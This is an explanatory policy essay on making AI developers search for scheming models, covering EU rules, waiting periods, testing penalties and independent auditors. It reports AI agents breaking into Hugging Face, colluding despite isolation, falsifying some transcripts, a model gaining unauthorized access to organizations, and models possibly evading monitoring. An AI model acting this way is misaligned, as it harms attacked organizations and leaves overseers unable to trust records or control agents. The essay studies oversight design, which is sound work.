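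Companies must describe their tests in a report to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. If a model deceived in 1% of runs, five samples would have a 5% chance of including a deceptive one. The office can ask for more samples and should routinely do so, because 300 would raise that chance to 95%.

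The Code is weaker on unreleased models. Companies must run lighter tests throughout development, but these don't have to meet the standards in the table. The full assessment is due by the time the model goes on the market. The company's own staff may have used it for months by then.

Outside evaluators also get free access after release, including to the chain of thought. Companies promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay their publications by more than 30 business days. Access after release can't make up for a danger missed during development, but it gives researchers more time than a few days before a launch would.

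### How much force the Code has

Signing the Code is voluntary. The binding duty to assess and reduce these risks comes from the EU's AI Act. Companies may show compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, but Meta did not. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detail, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

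The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself and require a company to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The European Commission can also tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though it prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue".

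The office began using these powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, connects them to the Hugging Face break-in and to an Anthropic model that gained unauthorized access to three organizations. The office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. By December 4, both companies were expected to face investigations, according to a Reuters story in ΚΥΠΕ's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026).

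It is less clear whether the law covers these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The outcome will matter for deception because the model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. If the law has little force until a model goes on sale, a company can postpone a serious search for deception until after the riskiest period.

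The AI Office may also lack the staff to judge a search well. Christoph describes the unit responsible for the most advanced models as small, and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. A small unit can check that a report has all its sections, but deciding whether the testers used the best methods takes much more work.

### Fixed waiting periods

A simpler rule would make developers wait a set time before using a new model. Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes one that applies inside the company, where the EU Code is weakest. It would work as follows:

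1. During training, the developer regularly saves versions of the model, called checkpoints.
2. It sends an auditor a hash of each one it may want to use. This is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, so the auditor can later confirm which version the developer tested without holding a copy.
3. For a fixed number of calendar days, staff may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. Wang suggests starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, because problems with long tasks, memory and large groups of agents take longer to appear.
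4. After that, the developer may use it more widely.

The developer can keep training the model while it waits. Wang considered blocking training too, but decided that this would encourage developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing. That was a good decision, since a rule meant to increase testing shouldn't make each test delay the next model. In an emergency, the auditor could allow the early use of one named checkpoint for a specific purpose, such as countering a model that is already causing damage.

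A fixed wait removes one incentive to cut testing short. If a model can't go into use before the 30th, for example, a manager can't speed up its release by canceling the last week of tests. The developer also loses less from a pause if it can fix the problem before the wait ends.

One difficulty with Wang's rule is deciding when it applies. It would cover a family of models once any checkpoint is "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete its wait. The developer has a reason to put off deciding that a checkpoint meets this standard. Wang would penalize a developer that wrongly claims its model isn't covered, but doesn't say how large the penalty should be.

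A minimum also has to account for small updates. Changing a single weight changes the model's hash, so a rule that ties tests to an exact hash would restart the required testing after every minor repair. A looser rule could accept tests of a sufficiently similar checkpoint, but then a developer might test a harmless early version and argue that the final one is close enough. An auditor could allow small repairs but require the developer to repeat a few of the most important tests.

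The waiting period also doesn't guarantee any testing. A developer could send the hash, leave the checkpoint untested for 10 days and still meet the waiting requirement. The auditor would need to check test records as well as dates.

Anthropic is trying a narrower version. In November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation that would stop developers, for an initial 60 to 90 days, from using a much more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment. The wait covers only research that makes AI more capable, so staff could still use the model for other work. Fourteen calendar days contain 10 business days, so a team that started testing on the first day would have half the testing time in the EU's example.

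Most of the argument about Anthropic's trial has concerned how much it would slow AI down:

| Estimate | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland: delay until AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for a 60–90 day wait |
| Lifland: delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months, for a 60–90 day wait |
| Gould and Bostock: delay until superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

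Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the effect is limited because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They and Lifland use the same group's forecasting model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. A short wait that hardly slowed progress could still be very useful for finding deception, depending on what the testers did with the time.

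Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, suggests requiring developers to release a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Millions of users would then test it in more situations than any team could invent. But they would also bear the risk, and ordinary users are poorly equipped to notice a model that hides what it is doing. Public release would therefore be a poor substitute for a careful search beforehand, though it could add useful evidence after one.

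AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against the opposite, delaying the public release but not development or internal use. Wang's rule works better against scheming because it restricts internal use first.

### Testing for the worst case

OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 is a good example of what a duty to use strong elicitation might involve. Once the model was released, anyone could download its weights and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and OpenAI couldn't take it back. So before the release, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible by training it on biology and cybersecurity tasks and training it not to refuse. OpenAI found that even this version performed worse than o3, an earlier model that it had placed below its "High" threshold in both areas.

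METR reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered six urgent:

| What METR asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check the reliability of ProtocolQA, a biology test | Fixed errors that had inflated scores and ran the models again |
| Train on data more like that test | Added biology protocols containing deliberate errors |
| Show how scores change when the model gets more computing to answer | Published this for one evaluation |
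| State what resources an attacker would have | Defined them in its paper |
| Separate refusals from a lack of ability | Published results for a version trained only not to refuse |
| Give clear criteria for reaching "High" | Did not publish any |

ProtocolQA mattered because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so a weak effort on this one test could have kept a model below the threshold. A duty to elicit a model's capabilities properly needs to be as detailed as METR's requests. A rule that simply required fine-tuning would not have led OpenAI to use the right data or correct a faulty test.

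The missing criteria are a serious gap because an outsider could see how hard OpenAI had tried but not what result would have counted as a finding. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning thresholds written down before it saw the results, but it didn't share them. METR suggested that developers at least show updated thresholds to the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation that uses them.

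OpenAI accepted only recommendations from the review that it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain, and it excluded the question of whether to release the model. A rule-maker could require an equally thorough review without letting the developer set such narrow terms.

The case also doesn't show that developers will make this effort when they could avoid it. In the base example, searching becomes worthwhile when outsiders are at least 92% likely to discover the problem anyway. With open weights, anyone with the skills could repeat the fine-tuning within weeks, so OpenAI had a strong reason to learn the result first. It has much less reason to test a private model for a tendency to deceive.

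The safety documents OpenAI has since proposed for its frontier training runs cover a much broader set of risks than the gpt-oss exercise did. But the guidelines are the company's own, and it can decide how much elicitation is enough.

Worst-case fine-tuning is also a better test for capabilities than for scheming, because the training may itself create a tendency to deceive. A rule on testing for scheming should require fine-tuning to find hidden abilities, and tests in varied, realistic situations to find out whether the model without fine-tuning uses those abilities against its developers.

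### What a skipped search has to cost

A minimum is useful only if breaking it costs more than it saves. The developer in the base example saves $55 million by not searching. If an audit catches a skipped search one time in four, the developer expects to pay a quarter of the penalty, so the penalty must exceed $220 million:

penalty > saving from not searching ÷ chance of being caught

The required penalty changes a good deal with the circumstances. The last column gives the annual turnover a company would need for the EU's 3% maximum to reach it:

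| Situation | Developer's saving | Penalty needed if audits catch one in four | Turnover needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base example | $55m | $220m | $7.3bn |
| The search also wrongly flags 5% of honest models | $150m | $600m | $20bn |
| The developer sees a 20% chance of scheming | $190m | $760m | $25.3bn |
| The developer runs a $1m search that catches 5% of scheming | $50m | $201m | $6.7bn |

A penalty set for the base example would not deter the developer that is most suspicious of its model. It would deter weak searches only if auditors recognized them as often as they noticed missing searches, which is unlikely. If auditors recognized one weak search in ten, the penalty would have to exceed about $500 million to deter them.

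The EU's maximum fine is large enough for the biggest companies. Christoph calculates that 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent, would be more than €9 billion. For a developer with €500 million in turnover, the maximum is €15 million, which would be too small in the base example even if every audit succeeded. But a pause would probably cost such a company less than $2 billion, so it would also save less by not looking. Regulators rarely impose the maximum.

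Stopping the model may work better than a fine. Suppose a developer that skips the search has to pause until it has searched properly, at the same $2 billion cost as a pause after a finding. Then a chance of being caught above 2.75% is enough to deter skipping. A developer avoids the search to escape a 3% chance of a pause, so it gains nothing if skipping carries about the same chance of one. The penalty also grows with the cost of a pause, so a regulator doesn't have to estimate that cost. The EU can already restrict or withdraw a model, but it would have to be willing to do so over missing tests and not just over proven danger.

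### Laws that punish ignorance

Courts have long dealt with people who preferred not to know things. In negligence law, a company can be liable for a danger it should have known about, even if it didn't. In the *T.J. Hooper* case, decided in the United States in 1932, two tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held these owners responsible because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI developer therefore couldn't rely on the excuse that its competitors didn't search for scheming either.

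Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that opinion, later proposed a rough test under which a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. In the base example, the search costs $10 million and carries a 3% chance of a $2 billion pause, for a total expected cost of $70 million. It prevents $600 million of expected harm (3% × $20 billion), so skipping it would be negligent by a wide margin.

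But people usually can't sue until somebody has suffered harm, which is why the penalty in the base example had to reach $1.1 billion. They must also normally show that a proper search would more likely than not have prevented the harm. They could show this for a search with a 60% detection rate but not for one with a 40% rate, even though running the 40% search would still leave society $350 million better off. A developer can therefore argue more easily that searching would have made no difference when scheming is harder to detect.

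Willful blindness is a narrower idea, which treats people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a competitor's deep fryer and hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. He missed the competitor's patent, and the US Supreme Court held the company liable. Under the court's test, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

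The doctrine catches the most cynical developers but misses the ordinary avoidance that a pause rule is likely to produce. A developer that hid a model's worrying transcripts from its testers, then relied on their clean report, would resemble the fryer company. The doctrine would not cover a developer that saw a 5% chance of scheming and kept postponing the test, because 5% is far from a high probability and deliberate delay is hard to distinguish from being busy.

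Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission may fine a company for negligent as well as intentional breaches, without waiting for harm. A clear testing minimum would make lawsuits easier, since a court could compare what the developer did with what the rule required. But developers might treat the minimum as all they need to do. American courts generally don't accept compliance with a regulation as complete proof of reasonable care, and a testing law should preserve that principle. A developer that had met the minimum but seen signs of deception in its model would still have a legal reason to investigate further.

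## Putting the search in outside hands

A penalty for weak searches only works if somebody can recognize them, and a developer has no reason to help. A rule could instead give the search to an external tester, such as a nonprofit, a government institute or an auditing firm. The tester doesn't lose $2 billion if the developer has to pause a model, so it has no financial reason to avoid finding evidence that would trigger a pause.

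This works much less well if the developer chooses the tester, pays it and decides what it may see. The cost of a pause then affects the search through those decisions. In the base example, a $10 million search catches 60% of scheming, and the developer expects to lose $55 million by running it. Suppose it hires a tester that charges the same but catches only 20%:

developer's gain = 5% × 20% × ($0.5bn − $2bn) − $10m = −$25m

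society's gain = 5% × 20% × ($20bn − $2bn) − $10m = +$170m

Hiring the weaker tester is worth $30 million to the developer, three times the price of the search, and costs society $360 million.

The developer could save this money even with an excellent tester, by allowing it only three days or keeping it from reading the model's chain of thought. It could also hire several testers and decide afterwards which report to release. If three honest testers each have an independent 60% chance of catching a scheming model, at least one of them will miss it 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). If the developer published only the most favorable report, that report would identify the scheming only about 22% of the time.

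Five decisions determine how independent an outside search really is:

| Decision | How a developer could use it to weaken the search | What would prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the tester | Hire whoever found least last time | An outside body assigns testers |
| Who pays | Renew only the convenient contracts | A common fund pays a fixed fee |
| What the tester can see | Withhold the riskiest models or their reasoning | A rule sets the minimum access |
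| Who may publish | Block the report or remove the evidence | A neutral person settles disputes over redactions |
| Who decides what follows | Thank the tester and carry on | A regulator decides, or the rule fixes the response |

In 2026 developers still made most of these decisions, although testers gained some valuable rights.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

Testers have increasingly asked to work inside the companies. METR (2026) warned in its June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because those models could have learned to evade monitoring. Tests of a nearly finished model can't rule that out. Apollo Research adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. A tester who can only send the model questions can't check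 that.

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls a pilot. Each group has a different job:

| Group | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed |
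| Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behavior | How well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
| Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals | Training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug them |

Apollo's assignment is the closest to a search for scheming. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months to examine the four claims about subversion that Apollo had earlier proposed as conditions for continuing frontier development. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, and records of behavior its monitors flagged. This is a big improvement on the three days Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra.

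OpenAI chose the training run, but METR can set its own priorities within it and revise its searches and experiments as it learns more. The two have tentatively agreed to a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire's role is harder to count as independent testing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Debugging help may be very useful to OpenAI, but a group that mainly helps researchers fix a training run is poorly placed to tell the public that the run is unsafe. OpenAI's protocols for the program include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which are especially important when an assessor could later become a supplier or a subsidiary.

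*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes terms between Transluce and OpenAI that leave OpenAI with considerable control. OpenAI must approve the staff whom Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the devices. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, read raw chains of thought and review selected evaluations, safety case documents and many transcripts. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

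If OpenAI and Transluce disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly. The committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, so managers can't keep a bad result from the people who oversee them. But the committee oversees the organization that would have to pause, so a regulator would be more impartial.

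The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about unreleased models, though it will examine at least one that only OpenAI's staff can use. If that model deceived its testers and the released models didn't, the public report would cover only the released ones. It would therefore leave out the period before release, when a scheming model could do a lot of damage inside the company.

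Under a different restriction, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The requirement protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings. But conversations may be the only way to learn that somebody proposed a test and a manager canceled it, since a test that never ran leaves no results to check.

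NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before they discuss anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of program, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

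In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The pilot doesn't provide that, and Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments, partly because nobody forced OpenAI to allow them, but thinks the company is retreating from the promise. So does Tomek Korbak, who was METR's technical contact at OpenAI until the company fired him and two other safety researchers, Wang and Balesni, in October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three write that the way OpenAI handled their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to work openly with outsiders. If they are right, formal permission to interview staff may not help testers much.

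The terms are still better than they were a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts at the time, which required testers to get written approval before publishing and treated their work, and even the terms of the agreement, as confidential. A developer with those rights could hire three testers and release only the most favorable report. Under the newer terms, OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affected its conclusions.

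Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI has published four priority areas and seven principles for assessors, one of which gives developers time to fix problems before publication. This delay is normal for security holes, which criminals could exploit as soon as the details come out. But if testers find that a model is deceptive, the developer might use the time to train away only the behavior they caught and then announce that it had solved the problem. Testers should therefore keep access to the original model and have the right to test the repaired one with methods the developer hasn't seen.

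### METR inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Two investigations that METR completed in 2026 show what outsiders can achieve under such terms. In the first, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to study how its agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days on the company's premises, though OpenAI had planned only two. OpenAI invited the team back to clear up questions, and then again to provide fuller transcripts after the team complained of gaps.

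The investigators analyzed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had also made small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts. An investigator looking for deception therefore can't assume that a model's records are genuine, and needs some records that the model couldn't have altered.

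OpenAI set the scope of the team's investigation, which was seven questions about events between June 26 and July 13. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat. Readers can learn a lot from the result about what the agents did, but much less about whether OpenAI should have caught them sooner, which someone judging the developer's search would need to know.

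OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. METR's private report contained over 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, the investigators say they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but it shows that refusing a fee doesn't make a tester independent. As long as companies choose whether to let outsiders in, a tester has to consider how its report will affect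 future invitations.

Anthropic gave METR more time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, ending on October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR again took no payment apart from free use of the models. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

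METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. METR could publish that conclusion freely, but the report opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, and withholding the information may even benefit safety. METR was able to include a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on the points where experts might disagree.

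The exact speedup matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is two years of progress in one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic published in August with the private version that METR read. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

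In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public would probably not have learned this without an outsider who could read both versions of the report. On METR's account, nothing Anthropic published was false, but a reader would have thought the company was further from the threshold than it was.

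In May, METR (2026) concluded that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions. Anthropic let METR review its work again a few months later and gave it more information. This is some evidence that companies don't always drop critical reviewers, at least when the reviewer is well known and people would notice its absence.

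Under the version of its policy adopted in February 2026, Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report only in certain circumstances. Anthropic appoints the reviewers, who should know AI safety research well and have no major conflicts of interest. They see the report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. This arrangement is good for checking Anthropic's reasoning, but the reviewers can't declare that a model has reached a threshold, and a review of a finished report may not uncover a test that Anthropic chose not to run.

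### Evidence or a verdict

Redactions matter more if outsiders are supposed to provide evidence as well as a conclusion. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that they should provide both. Cotra works at METR and took part in the Hugging Face investigation, so she has seen how much a company can ask to remove.

Cotra thinks it is too early for third parties to verify companies' safety claims, though many people want them to. She argues that the claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. She would rather have investigators form their own hypotheses, gather evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could judge the evidence for themselves.

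Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn which safety methods work elsewhere, which they rarely tell each other in private. Scientists outside the industry, who gain much less from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. This last benefit is relevant to the $30 million a developer can save by choosing a weak tester. If the report includes the tests, the number of runs and the transcripts, other researchers can see that a 20% search was unlikely to find much.

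A pause rule still needs someone to decide whether its trigger has been met. If 50 experts read the same evidence and disagree, the developer will probably carry on. Publishing the test transcripts also makes a finding more damaging to the developer, because customers can read them too, so it has even more reason to restrict what testers see. The sensible arrangement is to publish the evidence and leave the decision to a body that neither the developer nor the tester controls.

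### How much access is enough

An outsider with poor access can get a misleading result even if no one hides the report. In June 2026, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor complained that Claude Fable 5 had safeguards Anthropic hadn't disclosed. When the model failed a task, evaluators couldn't tell whether it lacked the ability or a safeguard had stopped it.

Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 tasks, and hidden safeguards interfered with 40 of the 70 it failed. Without the safeguards, it might have completed anywhere from 30 to 70. An evaluator who doesn't know about the interference would report 30% and could place the model below a threshold it had passed. Anthropic has good reason not to tell attackers how its safeguards work, but evaluators need only a notice each time a safeguard activates, or access to a version of the model without safeguards.

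Government testers have no commercial interest in the result, but they can't test a model's safeguards before release if the company finishes them too late. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the UK AI Security Institute couldn't verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 before OpenAI released it.

To make such gaps easier to describe, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access. They rank them by how much testers can see of the model and how much the developer tells them about it:

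| Level | What testers get | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | They can question the model and read its answers, with minimal background information | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | They can also see some internals, such as the probabilities it gives to words, and receive substantial information | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | They can examine all the internals and fine-tune the model, with comprehensive information | Step changes in capability, or decisions that depend on the result |

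Charnock and colleagues designed these levels for testing dangerous capabilities, but the levels would also be useful in tests for deception. A decision to pause would depend on what the search finds, so AL3 is the natural standard. In Anthropic's auditing game, the only team that failed was the one that could only talk to the model. Even AL3 would leave gaps, because testers also need earlier checkpoints and records of how staff used the model.

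The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Its *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much confidence an audit can justify. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the fourth, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. AVERI recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

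A scale like this could show readers whether "independently audited" means that a team spent a week asking a chatbot questions or a year inside the company. Regulators could also require a higher level as models become more capable. But an auditor with complete access can still use poor tests, so a high assurance level should never replace a measured detection rate on planted models.

### Assigning testers at random

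The best evidence on who should select and pay the tester comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

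- they assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- they paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund;
- independent technicians measured some of the pollution again to check the auditors' readings;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the rules. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer rely on auditors to pass them anyway.

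The last result matters for AI because it suggests that honest testing can lower p as well as raise d. A developer that expects a tester it didn't choose has more reason to build an honest model.

Credit ratings offer similar evidence. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, examines what happened in 1974, when the rating agency Standard & Poor's began charging bond issuers instead of investors. The paper reports that S&P's ratings had been lower than those of Moody's, which already charged issuers, and that they rose to match Moody's after the change. The change in who paid could have this effect without anyone bribing an analyst.

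The evidence from Gujarat's audits applies less directly to AI testing for several reasons. Duflo and colleagues changed selection, payment and checking together, so nobody can tell how much random assignment would achieve alone. The old audits were also extremely bad, and groups such as METR and Apollo care about their reputations. More fundamentally, a second technician can check a chimney reading by measuring again, but there is no comparable measurement of whether a model is scheming. Planted models are the closest equivalent to the repeat measurements. A fund could slip them into testers' ordinary work and pay more to teams that caught them without raising false alarms.

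A common fund would cost little compared with the value of the searches. If a thorough search costs $10 million and developers produce 20 important models a year, the fund needs $200 million a year, which it could collect as a levy on all developers. In the base example, each search is worth $530 million to society. But even if the fund paid for the search, a finding would still lead to a pause, so the developer would have a reason to obstruct a tester it couldn't choose. If a rule changed how testers are selected and paid but left their access to negotiation, the developer could still obstruct the search by limiting that access.

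The EU's Code requires outside evaluators in most cases but lets companies appoint them. Regulators could change only who appoints the evaluators and keep the rest of the system.

### Secrecy, security and scarce testers

Developers have real secrets, and an assessor who works at several companies could unintentionally carry ideas between them, a risk Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. Confidentiality agreements and redactions help, but the developer shouldn't make the final decision about what is confidential. In METR's joint exercise with four companies in early 2026, each company approved which of its non-public information could appear in the report. A neutral referee with access to the full version could settle disputes and make sure a company removed only what would help its competitors.

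Secrecy is also a weaker objection when the subject is deception. A transcript of a model lying to its supervisor usually reveals less about how to build a better model than data on computing and benchmarks does. Raw chains of thought are an exception because competitors could train on them, which makes OpenAI's limit of thirty passages easier to understand. But thirty well-chosen passages, with paraphrases of the rest, can still prove that a model deceived people.

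Technology may eventually reduce how much developers and outside testers need to trust each other. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) discusses cryptography and special hardware that could let testers examine a model without learning the developer's secrets or revealing their tests. Keeping the tests hidden matters a great deal for scheming, because a developer that has seen them could train its next model to pass them. Charnock and colleagues caution that these tools must become more efficient before they can work reliably on the largest models.

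Giving outsiders access also creates security risks, because somebody could steal the weights or misuse a version without safeguards. Other industries handle similar dangers with temporary accounts, secure reading rooms, background checks and logs of everything a visitor opens. OpenAI took similar precautions when it approved Transluce's staff and insisted on company devices. But a developer that reads the logs can see what the testers suspect, and one that approves staff can reject the most persistent investigator. A security officer outside the developer's management could review the logs and approve staff without telling the developer what the testers are looking for.

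The shortage of good testers is the hardest objection to answer. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, and Apollo's pilot will take about 100. The same few groups appear in nearly every arrangement. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. With only three or four groups to choose from, random assignment would be fairly predictable, and a newcomer will search a company's systems less well than a team that has spent months learning them.

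People also move between testers and developers. Mikita Balesni helped found Apollo before joining OpenAI, and Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI. Banning everyone with such a history would exclude many of the best people. A more practical rule would assign a team to a developer for a fixed term of perhaps three years, which the developer could neither shorten nor renew, and require the team's members to wait before taking a job there. The team would have time to learn the systems and could not lose the assignment because of what it found.

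Until there are more testers, a fund could assign them to a random sample of models after developers have published their own results. If outside testers examined one model in four and detected scheming in 60% of the scheming models they examined, a developer that had reported a clean result for a scheming model would face a 15% chance of being contradicted. Whether that is enough depends on the consequences for the developer, but the chance is much higher than when the developer picks the tester.

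## Protecting those who look and report

Even a good outside tester will miss much of what happens inside an AI company. Others could find or report what the tester misses, but they may be penalized for it. A developer that reports its own finding risks fines and lawsuits. A researcher who probes a public model without permission may lose their account or end up in court, and an employee who reveals a canceled test may lose their job. A safe harbor protects them from penalties if they meet set conditions.

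### How much a safe harbor can remove

The base example left out fines and lawsuits that follow from a finding. Suppose they would add $1 billion, because regulators and customers could use the developer's own report to show that the model had already deceived people. K rises from $2 billion to $3 billion:

developer's gain = 3% × ($0.5bn − $3bn) − $10m = −$85m

A perfect safe harbor would remove the added $1 billion and cut the developer's loss by $30 million, back to $55 million. The pause would remain, so the developer would still do better by not searching.

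A safe harbor matters more when the required response is mild. If a finding led to a response costing $0.3 billion instead of a pause, the same fines and lawsuits would raise the developer's loss from $4 million to $34 million, and a safe harbor would remove nearly all of that loss.

### Polluters who report themselves

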